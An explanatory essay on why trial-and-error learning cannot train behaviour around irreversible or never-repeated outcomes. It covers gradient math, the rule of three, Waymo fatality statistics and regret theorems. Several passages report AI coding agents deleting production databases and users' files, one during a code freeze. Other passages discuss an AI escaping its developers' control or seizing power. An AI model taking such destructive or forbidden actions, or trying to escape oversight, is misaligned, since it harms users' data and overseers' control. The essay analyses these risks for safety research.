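# Why trial-and-error learning cannot train behavior on irreversible, never-repeated outcomes

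## What does trial-and-error learning need, and which outcomes can it not use?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes slightly so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers have used it to train agents that fly helicopters and play backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models that write software and operate computers. The method is attractive because nobody has to know the right action in advance, but it requires letting the agent make mistakes.

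For most tasks, a failed attempt, such as a lost game or a program that fails its tests, uses only a little computing time. Trial-and-error learning cannot directly use results that are final, happen only once, or come to light after training has ended. An AI system could not, for example, have learned a one-off strategic move, such as escaping its developers' control, by practising the real thing. Developers also cannot train a system on a situation that is too dangerous to stage, even if they want it to behave well there.

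### The learning loop

*Cliff Walking*, a beginner's exercise in Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments, shows the whole procedure. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four squares high and twelve wide. The goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move, or 100 if it steps off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. One sensible route follows the cliff's edge and takes 13 moves, for a score of −13. Another goes up to the top row first and takes 17 moves, for a score of −17.

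The agent starts without any of this information. Suppose it keeps a table with one entry for each direction in each of the 37 squares where it can stand, 148 entries in all. Each entry is a running estimate of the score that follows that move, and starts at zero. On its first attempt the agent steps right, falls, and receives −100. A common rule moves the entry a fixed fraction of the way towards the score that followed. If the fraction is one tenth, the entry for "right, from the start" drops from 0 to −10. A second fall takes it to −19 and a third to −27.1. (The full rule also counts the estimated future score from the next square, which this sketch ignores.) The agent mostly picks the direction with the best entry, so it soon stops stepping right at that spot. It still picks at random now and then, which researchers call exploration, because a route it never tries might turn out better.

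In this example, the rule the agent uses to choose a move in each square is its *policy*. One complete crossing is an *episode*, and putting the agent back at the start is a *reset*. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, because no table could hold an entry for every camera image or every state of a company's code, but they repeat the same loop of acting, observing, scoring, adjusting and resetting.

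In a slippery version of the exercise, the agent sometimes slides sideways, so the right route depends on how often it falls. Walking the edge saves 4 points per crossing and a fall loses 100, so the edge is better only if the agent falls on fewer than about one crossing in 25. The agent can estimate that rate by walking the edge a few hundred times and accepting any falls.

### Four requirements

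Those falls are useful because four conditions hold.

1. The sample contains the outcome: at some point during training, the agent falls.
2. Something observes the fall and turns it into a score.
3. The learner survives the fall and can still change.
4. There are further crossings on which the lesson applies.

A single fall seldom satisfies the first condition. Leike (2016) explains in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that textbook algorithms typically rely on visiting every state several times, or even infinitely often. Model-free agents learn directly which actions bring reward and have no internal model for predicting consequences. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that such an agent avoids a disastrous action only after trying it or a similar one.

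Experiments by Saunders and colleagues suggest that a trial-and-error learner may keep causing disasters even after experiencing many of them. The researchers designated certain events in Atari video games as catastrophic and penalized the agent for them. In Pong, the catastrophe was letting the paddle drift near the bottom of the screen, and the penalty exceeded anything the agent could win by playing. The agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time, but the rate of violations levelled off above zero. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to catastrophic forgetting: while the agent stayed out of the zone, its network gradually lost what it had learned about the penalty, and the agent had to go back in to relearn it. A learner like this must keep experiencing the events it is learning to avoid.

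The second condition is easy to overlook because games always have a score, but ordinary work often lacks one. For example, an agent that corrupts a file still receives a full score for the task if nobody opens the file until the next year.

### Sorting outcomes by the requirement that fails

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "catastrophe" for any error that later good behavior cannot repair, and gives a self-driving car's crash as one example. A fatal crash is irreparable for the people in the car, but for the driving software it is a rare event that can happen again. The software's maker can log the crash, score it and retrain, and other cars will drive on similar roads. However, a training run of ordinary length may include no fatal crash, in which case the software has no crash score to learn from.

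Deleting a database can be just as permanent for its owner, yet it makes much better training material. Several cases have been reported. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that should have prevented any change. In April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of a small software firm, PocketOS, with one call to its cloud provider, as the firm's founder recounted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The loss looked final, but the provider later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss, apparently permanent, of a finished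 season and months of work.

Although this is a unique misfortune for each owner, the agent's developer can treat it as one more instance of a familiar type and stage as many others as it likes. OpenAI's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the models were working. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, for the next model, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This training meets all four requirements: the developer can produce the situation on demand, a check of the edits can supply the score, the model carries on to the next attempt, and real users will present it with similar situations after release.

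In July 2026, developers saw a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete files and whole production databases, as Techzine reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* concerns the investor Matt Shumer, who lost most of the files in a home directory during what began as a cleanup task. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux looked into the reports and described a common pattern in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Most often, the user had given the agent full access without the usual protections. The agent then tried to redefine the setting that holds the home directory's location, to get a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory itself by mistake. Practice with conflicting edits does not obviously prepare a model to avoid that mistake. But because it happened to several users, Sottiaux could identify the pattern and OpenAI could build safeguards against it.

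The lesson came too late for the copies already running on users' machines. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning and then deploy it "with frozen parameters", as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) puts it. From then on the system acts but does not change, so it learns nothing from a deletion, whether that happens one hour or ten years later. A successor can learn from the damage, but only if someone notices it, connects it with the action that caused it, and starts another round of training. These steps can easily fail when results are slow to appear. It may take thirty years to find out whether an agent gave sound pension advice, and by then the model that gave it will be long out of use. The same problem occurs within training when an episode ends before the consequences of an action do, because the final score does not include anything that happens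 afterward.

The third requirement, that the learner survives, fails in the case the cliff exercise is named after. Leike's thesis compares an agent in an Atari game with a robot in the world. The game agent starts over when it loses, so it has little reason to explore carefully. A robot that drives off a real cliff may be wrecked, and then it learns nothing from the mistake. Leike also gives the example of crossing the street at the wrong moment, and concludes that "some mistakes must be avoided without any training examples." According to Leike, humans avoid such mistakes with the help of natural reflexes and what society teaches them.

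In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how a lone learner performs without resets. In one of their simulations, a robot arm moves objects around on a table and cannot reach anything it pushes over the edge. As they moved the target positions closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently lost rose from 10% to 95% without resets and stayed at zero with them. To check whether the losses arose simply because the task had become harder, they also built a version with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could retrieve them, and no run ended in permanent loss.

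If εᵢ is the chance that step i takes an agent into a state it cannot recover from, its chance of avoiding such states for n steps is (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ). With a constant risk of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The agent could keep its long-run chances above zero by reducing the risk quickly enough that the εs add up to a finite number. A lone learner has trouble doing this by trial and error because it does not survive the experience that would teach it where the danger is. One method that Shaik and Venkataraman tested learned a policy that crossed a simulated trap safely every time, but it got caught in the trap while exploring, so a single physical robot might never have reached that policy.

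Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. Some work assumes periodic resets, and some assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Without some assumption of this kind, no learner can guarantee good results.

### Irreversible for whom?

Whether a fall ends learning depends on what counts as the learner. When a character in an Atari game dies, the program that controls it can keep learning, because another program restarts the game. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times on the way to mastery. Without supervision, their own agents caused more than ten thousand of the designated catastrophes in each of three games, and training continued.

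A fleet of machines can achieve something similar in the physical world. If a thousand cars share one policy, a crash that destroys one can change how the other 999 drive, as long as the crash data survives. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes such a pooled system with up to 96 robots. When a robot fails at its task, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the closest matches, typically ten, and trains the shared policy more heavily on the robots' actions in those matches. Success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials, on two robots that had contributed no training data. Across the fleet, a robot developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, while the others kept collecting data.

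The system counts as reinforcement learning only in a slightly loose sense, because the policy imitates recorded successes and failures only influence what it imitates. Human operators also labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset each workspace by hand. The failures were mild, since a badly packed phone did not endanger the robot. The experiment is therefore evidence for pooling, where one robot's failure improves the behavior of all the robots, but only indirect evidence for learning from a robot's destruction.

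Evolution can shape behavior around outcomes that kill the individual, because the population is the learner, if that is the right word. An animal that dies walking off a cliff learns nothing, but the next generation descends from the animals that kept back. After enough generations, the young hesitate at a cliff edge even though they have never fallen from one. The reflexes in Leike's account of human caution presumably evolved this way, as individuals without them left fewer descendants.

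These larger learners also face outcomes from which they can learn little or nothing. A fleet of cars can learn from one crash, but hardly from a faulty update that wrecks every car on the same morning and bankrupts the manufacturer. A species cannot learn from its own extinction. A nuclear war between great powers, or a seizure of power by an AI system, could kill or displace everyone able to learn from it. Even if competent people came through it, they might never have another occasion to apply what they learned.

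Trial-and-error learning needs attempts so alike that what scored well in one would score well in the next, and enough of them to tell skill from luck. How unique an event is depends partly on how one describes it, and a historian would class the next war between great powers with 1914. But belonging to the same class does not make events similar or numerous enough to learn from in this way. If an AI tries to seize power and fails, the developers remain in charge and can study the attempt and train against it. If it succeeds, they can no longer train anything, so the only real attempts they can ever use as training material are failed ones. This also means that no earlier success could have strengthened the actions the AI needed.

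## Why does an outcome that is almost never sampled teach the learner nothing?

A trial-and-error learner can learn only from outcomes that occur during training, and very rare outcomes are usually absent. The math is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, which are used for most reinforcement learning of large neural networks.

### What the update adds up

A neural network's behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. A policy-gradient method looks for the direction in which to change θ so that the average reward rises. It estimates this direction, the gradient, from N recorded episodes:

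gradient ≈ (1/N) × Σᵢ Rᵢ × ∇ log π(actions in episode i)

Here Rᵢ is the reward in episode i, and π is the probability that the policy gave to the actions the agent took. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make those actions more likely. Each episode therefore pushes the policy towards repeating those actions in proportion to the reward, or away from them if the reward is negative. Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and many methods for training language models descend from it.

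The exact gradient sums over every episode that could occur, weighting each by its probability. The estimate includes only the episodes that did occur, so the penalty for an episode that never happened has no effect on the update, whether it is a thousand points or a billion.

The usual refinements don't solve this problem. Most current versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before multiplying, which makes the estimate less noisy. Some also train a second network to predict future reward. Both the baseline and the second network are based on the same episodes, so neither reflects an event that is missing from them.

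### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose an agent can take a risky action that earns 1 point per episode but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million points. Declining earns nothing. The expected loss is 10 points per episode, so the action is worth 1 − 10 = −9 points on average, and the agent should always decline.

If the agent takes the action in 100,000 training episodes, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of training runs, each of those episodes contributes a gradient term of strength 1 that makes the action more likely. Declining earns zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. By the end, the agent takes the risky action almost every time, and the training log contains no evidence of a mistake.

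If one disaster does occur, it pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 10 million, a hundred times that of all the successes combined. The agent probably learns to decline, which is correct, but the estimate of the action's value is still far from the true value.

| Disasters in 100,000 episodes | Chance | Estimated value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | +1 |
| One | 9.0% | −99 |
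| Two or more | 0.5% | −199 or lower |

No run of this length gives an estimate close to −9. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to −9 over a great many runs, but a developer has only one run or a few.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the truth. The reward from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 10 million × √0.000001 = 10,000 points. Averaging over 100,000 episodes divides this by √100,000, or about 316, so the standard error is about 32 points, while the action's true value is −9.

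Raising the penalty teaches the agent nothing about the danger in the many runs without a disaster, because those runs come out exactly as before. Doubling it to 20 million lowers the action's true value to −19, but it also doubles the standard error to about 63, because it adds noise to the few runs that contain a disaster.

Engineers often do the opposite and cap extreme rewards, because one huge value can ruin a network's training. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) limits every reward for its Atari agent to between −1 and +1. With that cap, the disaster in this example would subtract only one point, and even an agent that had experienced it would keep taking the risk.

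More training helps, but the learner needs about three million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once. Reducing the standard error to 1 point requires 100 million episodes, which would include around a hundred disasters. That many disasters may be acceptable in a simulation, where developers can also make the event artificially common, but not when they are real.

A disaster that is rare in training can still happen often in use. If the finished agent causes a disaster once in a million runs and users run it a million times a day, it will cause about one disaster a day. The developer would soon notice and retrain it, unless the first disaster made that impossible.

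### How much a clean record proves

A record without disasters contains some information, although the gradient does not use it. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly consider such a record surprising if its chance is below 5%, so they find the largest plausible p by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*, and it means that n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

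After 100,000 episodes without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, thirty times the real rate in the example. The action would be worth −299 at that rate and +1 at a rate of zero, and the record is compatible with both. The action is worth taking only if the disaster rate is below 1 in 10 million, and showing that would take 30 million episodes without a disaster.

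This calculation also requires knowing that the disaster is possible and roughly how much harm it would do, and neither fact is in the record.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

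Even that would only set an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. If deaths occurred as often as they do with human drivers, this would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost exactly the smaller distance. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), it presumably passed 275 million in early July.

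By then, however, at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. According to *Report 30270-9724* (2025), a crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, an empty Waymo was standing in a queue of traffic in San Francisco in January 2025 when an SUV hit the queue at extreme speed. A person in another vehicle and an animal died. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and noted that the Waymo was not to blame.

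The other death came in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* describes a Waymo slowing to turn into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit it from behind, the rider fell into the next lane, and another car struck the rider and drove off. (A third death falls after the June cut-off. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, as police told FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.)

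If both of these deaths count, the 95% upper bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 2.3 deaths per 100 million, more than twice the human rate of 1.09. Waymo would then need to reach about 578 million miles with no further death to match the RAND standard. If neither death counts, the bound is 1.10 per 100 million, slightly above the human rate.

Leaving these deaths out seems fair to Waymo, since the reports describe other drivers running into its cars, as is typical of its serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. But the human figure also includes people who died through someone else's mistake, so they would have to be left out too.

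The comparison is rough in other ways. The human rate counts each death once, however many cars were in the crash, but counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo attributes the whole death to Waymo's miles. The national rate also covers motorcycles and all kinds of road, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo advises against using a national average and says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

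The same miles are enough to measure more common outcomes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. The driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes over its full 271.3 million miles, or 841 crashes avoided. It would be odd if cars that injure so many fewer people killed more, but that is an inference from injuries, and the death count alone cannot yet support it.

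### A driver that keeps changing

The rule of three assumes n trials of the same thing, but the 271.3 million miles were driven by a series of software versions. The report on the Tempe crash lists the driving system as Version 10, and a July 2026 crash report to NHTSA (2026) lists Version 11. Waymo pools all releases in its statistics because, it says, splitting them would leave too few miles for each version to detect anything.

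Pooling miles across versions is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before, and most updates are probably improvements. But an update can also introduce a fault, and miles driven before the update provide no evidence about that fault. Restarting the count with every release isn't feasible either, because each version would have too few miles. Waymo's total was 127 million miles in September 2025, according to Understanding AI. Even if a single version had driven every mile from then until the end of the following June, it would have driven about 144 million, roughly half of what RAND's calculation requires.

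Fixing a problem also changes the system being measured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo gave all the affected cars an interim remedy, which presumably made them safer, but a strict count of miles for the repaired system starts at zero. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about deaths. A company close to its safety target will probably see no fatal failure in testing, and if it does, the redesign that follows may make the data on deaths obsolete.

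Zhao and colleagues also show how much the 275 million miles depends on prior belief. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An engineer might already be 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, separately verified system can always bring the car to a safe stop. That engineer needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people. An engineer who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. The first engineer's figure is more than 200 million miles below the 275 million because of knowledge that did not come from driving, so it is only as reliable as that knowledge.

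### How surviving misleads a learner

So far, the disaster has brought a large penalty but left the learner running. If it also destroys the learner, only runs without a disaster reach the end of training. In the worked example, every completed run would end with an estimated value of +1, whatever the true risk. A developer could still work out the disaster rate by counting the destroyed runs, but not by looking only at the finished agents, since they would all have the same estimate.

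People make a milder version of this mistake even when they are free to gather more evidence. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) reports an experiment in which a hundred students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description with the exact odds. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before making one choice that counted.

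In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 20% of those who pressed buttons. People who learned from experience chose as if the rare event, good or bad, mattered less than its probability warranted.

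Small samples account for much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times, or seven or eight times per button, and a person who draws seven or eight times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 43% to 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws influenced the choice more than earlier ones, which shrinks the effective sample further. An artificial agent can draw far more often, but the expected number of rare events in the sample matters more than the number of draws. That expected number was about 0.75 for the students, and it is 0.1 for the agent in the worked example after 100,000 episodes.

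A learner that has suffered the rare loss can make the opposite error and become too cautious. Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. They simulated learners that repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one, and shifted towards whichever had given good results. Although the learners had no built-in dislike of risk, they drifted towards the safe option even when the risky one was just as good on average.

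This happens because the learner stops choosing a risky option that starts badly, so it never finds out that the option was better than it looked. If the option starts with a lucky streak, the learner keeps choosing it and soon discovers that it had overestimated it.

Suppose a risky option gives +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%, while a safe option always gives 0. The risky option is better, averaging +0.2 per try. Suppose also that each learner abandons it for good as soon as their running total falls below zero. Four in ten learners quit after the first try. The chance of ever quitting is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, so two thirds of learners end up permanently avoiding the better option.

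Understanding AI describes two incidents that suggest something like this may have happened with driverless cars. In 2023 another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Waymo's engineers may have responded by making their own cars more reluctant to move after a collision. In November 2025 a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the car off. The connection between the incidents is a guess, but staying still is usually the right lesson to draw from the Cruise case, and it was wrong when the car was on the teenager's foot.

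The worked example can produce this error too, with one change. Let the disaster cost 100,000 points instead of 10 million. The expected loss drops to a tenth of a point per episode, so the action is now worth +0.9 and the agent should take it. If the disaster happens to strike in the thousandth episode, the average so far is 1 − 100 = −99, and the agent will probably give the action up. Without another disaster, the average would climb back to zero after 100,000 episodes and to +0.9 after a million, but the agent has stopped trying long before then. (A neural network may also forget the disaster and drift back, as the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues did.)

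Researchers normally counter the hot stove effect with exploration, which makes the agent retry rejected options now and then. If a rejected option is actually harmless, the agent finds out with little loss. But the agent cannot tell beforehand which rejected options are harmless, so exploration also makes it retry harmful ones, and a single retry may do permanent damage.

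## Is there a proof that no learner can be safe where mistakes are permanent?

A short proof shows that if a learner knows nothing about which action does permanent damage, every rule for choosing actions fails badly in some environment. A better exploration rule therefore cannot remove this danger in general. The proof does not cover a learner that has relevant knowledge or can gather it safely before making the dangerous choice.

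### Markov decision processes and regret

Theorists usually describe an environment as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step (usually between 0 and 1), and a table of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Cliff Walking is a simple case, with squares as states and the four directions as actions.

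The learner does not know the table. *Regret* measures what this ignorance costs:

regret after T steps = expected total reward of the best policy − expected total reward of the learner

Both start in the same state, and the best policy is the one that someone who knew the table would choose. A learner has to try things, so some regret is normal, and theorists mostly care about how fast it grows. If it grows like √T, the learner has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 points per step, and 1,000 points after a million steps, or 0.001 points per step. The average loss goes to zero, so in this sense the learner has learned its environment. Theorists call such regret *sublinear*. If regret instead grows in proportion to T, the average loss per step never shrinks. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *trap* as a state that forces this kind of loss on any agent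 that enters it.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent in a corridor must go through one of two doors. One leads to a room that gives 1 point per step forever, the other leads to a room that never gives any points, and neither room has an exit. The good room is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, but the corridor looks the same in both. Hutter (2000) described a pair of environments like this in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

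Let q be the probability that the agent goes left. The agent has seen nothing that differs between the two worlds, so q is the same in both. If heaven is on the left, the agent misses it with probability 1 − q and loses (1 − q)T points on average. If heaven is on the right, it loses qT on average. Since q and 1 − q add up to 1, at least one of them is a half or more. So whatever the agent does, in at least one of the two worlds it loses, on average, at least half of the points it could have earned.

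More intelligence or computing power would not help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it takes its first step. After that step it knows, but it can no longer use the knowledge.

The size of the loss depends on how many of the choices are bad. With ten doors and only one heaven, an agent's worst-case loss is at least 90%. With ten doors and only one hell, an agent that picks at random loses 10% on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

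### How the standard guarantees avoid the problem

Researchers have nevertheless proved sublinear regret for many algorithms. The proofs either assume there are no permanent rooms or measure success in a way that doesn't count their effect.

Periodic resets would make the corridor nearly harmless. If somebody returned the agent to the corridor every 1,000 steps, an agent that chose the wrong door first would lose 1,000 points once and use the other door from then on. Over a million steps, that is a loss of 0.1%.

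Other proofs assume a *communicating* process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measure how long recovery can take by the *diameter*, D. This is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. With S states and A actions, their algorithm has regret of at most about D × S × √(A × T) over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least about √(D × S × A × T) in some environment with the same D, S and A.

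If hell had an exit that took 100 steps to reach, D would be about 100 and the agent would lose about 100 points by choosing wrongly, however long it ran. Without an exit, D is infinite and the upper bound no longer limits the loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner wrote that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds".

Their algorithm would also behave badly without this assumption. Of all the environments that fit the data so far, it picks the one where it could earn the most reward and acts as if that one were real. If the rewards turn out lower than expected, it corrects its estimates. This optimism is an efficient way to learn when the agent can recover from a wrong guess in a limited number of steps. But in the corridor, it sends the agent through a door because heaven might be behind it.

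Some theorists instead define regret more leniently, comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in hell then counts as a success, since no other action would earn it more. Hutter had proposed counting the choice of door as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, which he called "fairer" because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That seems right as a judgment of the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't help anyone who has to live with the result. Kosoy observes that algorithms that achieve low regret under the lenient definition in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

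### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that *asymptotic optimality* leads to disaster, even though it is a very lenient standard. It requires only that an agent do as well as possible, in the long run, from its current position.

The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's gap at each step is the difference between the best value still attainable and the value of its policy. The agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could generate. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time shrinks to zero. The environments may involve chance, need not be Markov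 decision processes, and never restart.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring falls to zero over time, but that alone doesn't make it safe, because an agent can explore ever more rarely and still explore infinitely often. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration has a 10% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving is about 24% after a million steps and 6% after a trillion, and keeps falling towards zero.

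The 2020 theorem covers any event definable from the agent's history, including the agent's own destruction. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recurring and recognizable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to reach that point. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

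The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent passes a red lever again and again but pulls it only five times. A second world is identical until the agent pulls the lever a sixth time, after which it receives the maximum reward forever. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it never makes the sixth pull in either. But in the second world, pulling the lever is worth 1 every time the agent passes it, and the agent's own policy is worth less by a margin that does not shrink, so the agent fails the standard there.

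To meet the standard everywhere, the agent has to keep pulling the lever forever. The same argument applies to any plan in any recurring situation. If each pull has the same small chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival falls towards zero.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent has unlimited time, and dangerous opportunities keep recurring. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, they must also make up a lasting share of all steps.
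- No course of action in the true world brings the agent close to the maximum value, since an agent already in heaven would have nothing to gain from the lever. Cohen and colleagues add that all the known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even without this assumption.
- The agent must succeed in every computable environment, including ones as perverse as the world with the lever.

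The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. It would not apply to an agent that dismissed the lever world as absurd, but that agent would fail if the lever world were real. As a child, one author wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. Most people would say he chose well, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to try it.

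In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) had already doubted that the weak version was a good goal. They noted that an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap, because the best policy there may be easy to find, and that BayesExp, an agent designed to satisfy it, must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The theorem is therefore mainly an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal. It is less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular AI system, because it gives no time by which the disaster must occur. It also doesn't apply to a system that stops learning once released, since such a system would not become optimal in every computable environment.

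### Acting on a prior

An agent that can't guarantee success in every world can still try to do as well as possible on average, weighting each world by how likely it seems at the start. These initial probabilities are its *prior*, and a policy with the highest weighted average reward is *Bayes-optimal*.

Suppose the agent in the two-door corridor gives each world a probability of one half. Its average loss is ½ × (1 − q)T + ½ × qT = T/2, whatever q is. Theorists call a prior *learnable* if some agent's average regret per step goes to zero as the time available grows. This prior is unlearnable, and priors that include traps generally are too. Kosoy stresses that the problem arises even with a finite number of candidate environments, and the corridor example has only two.

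If the agent is 90% confident that heaven is on the left, the Bayes-optimal policy is to go left. The agent then loses T/10 on average. The loss remains a tenth of T as T grows, but no other policy does better on this prior.

Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can find out where the traps are from a safe distance, for example by reading a reliable map that hangs in the corridor. But checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, and so is computing a Bayes-optimal policy. No known method for either problem stays fast in every case as the numbers of states and candidate worlds grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so real agents have to approximate.

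Bayes-optimal behavior is also only as good as the prior. Leike and Hutter show this with a prior they call *dogmatic*. They take any computable policy, however mediocre, and give most of the probability to a world where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations are the same as it would otherwise expect, so it never sees evidence against the existence of such a world.

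For instance, if the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 99%, it will follow the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the policy gets every third digit right. The agent will stick to the policy and score one third, while random guessing would score a half. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent avoids the alternatives without ever having had a bad experience with them.

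Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. An agent's designers therefore have to judge for themselves which dangers the agent should take seriously.

### What a little knowledge changes

The Heaven or Hell proof is about the worst case for an agent with no relevant knowledge. An agent that knows where heaven is goes there and has no regret.

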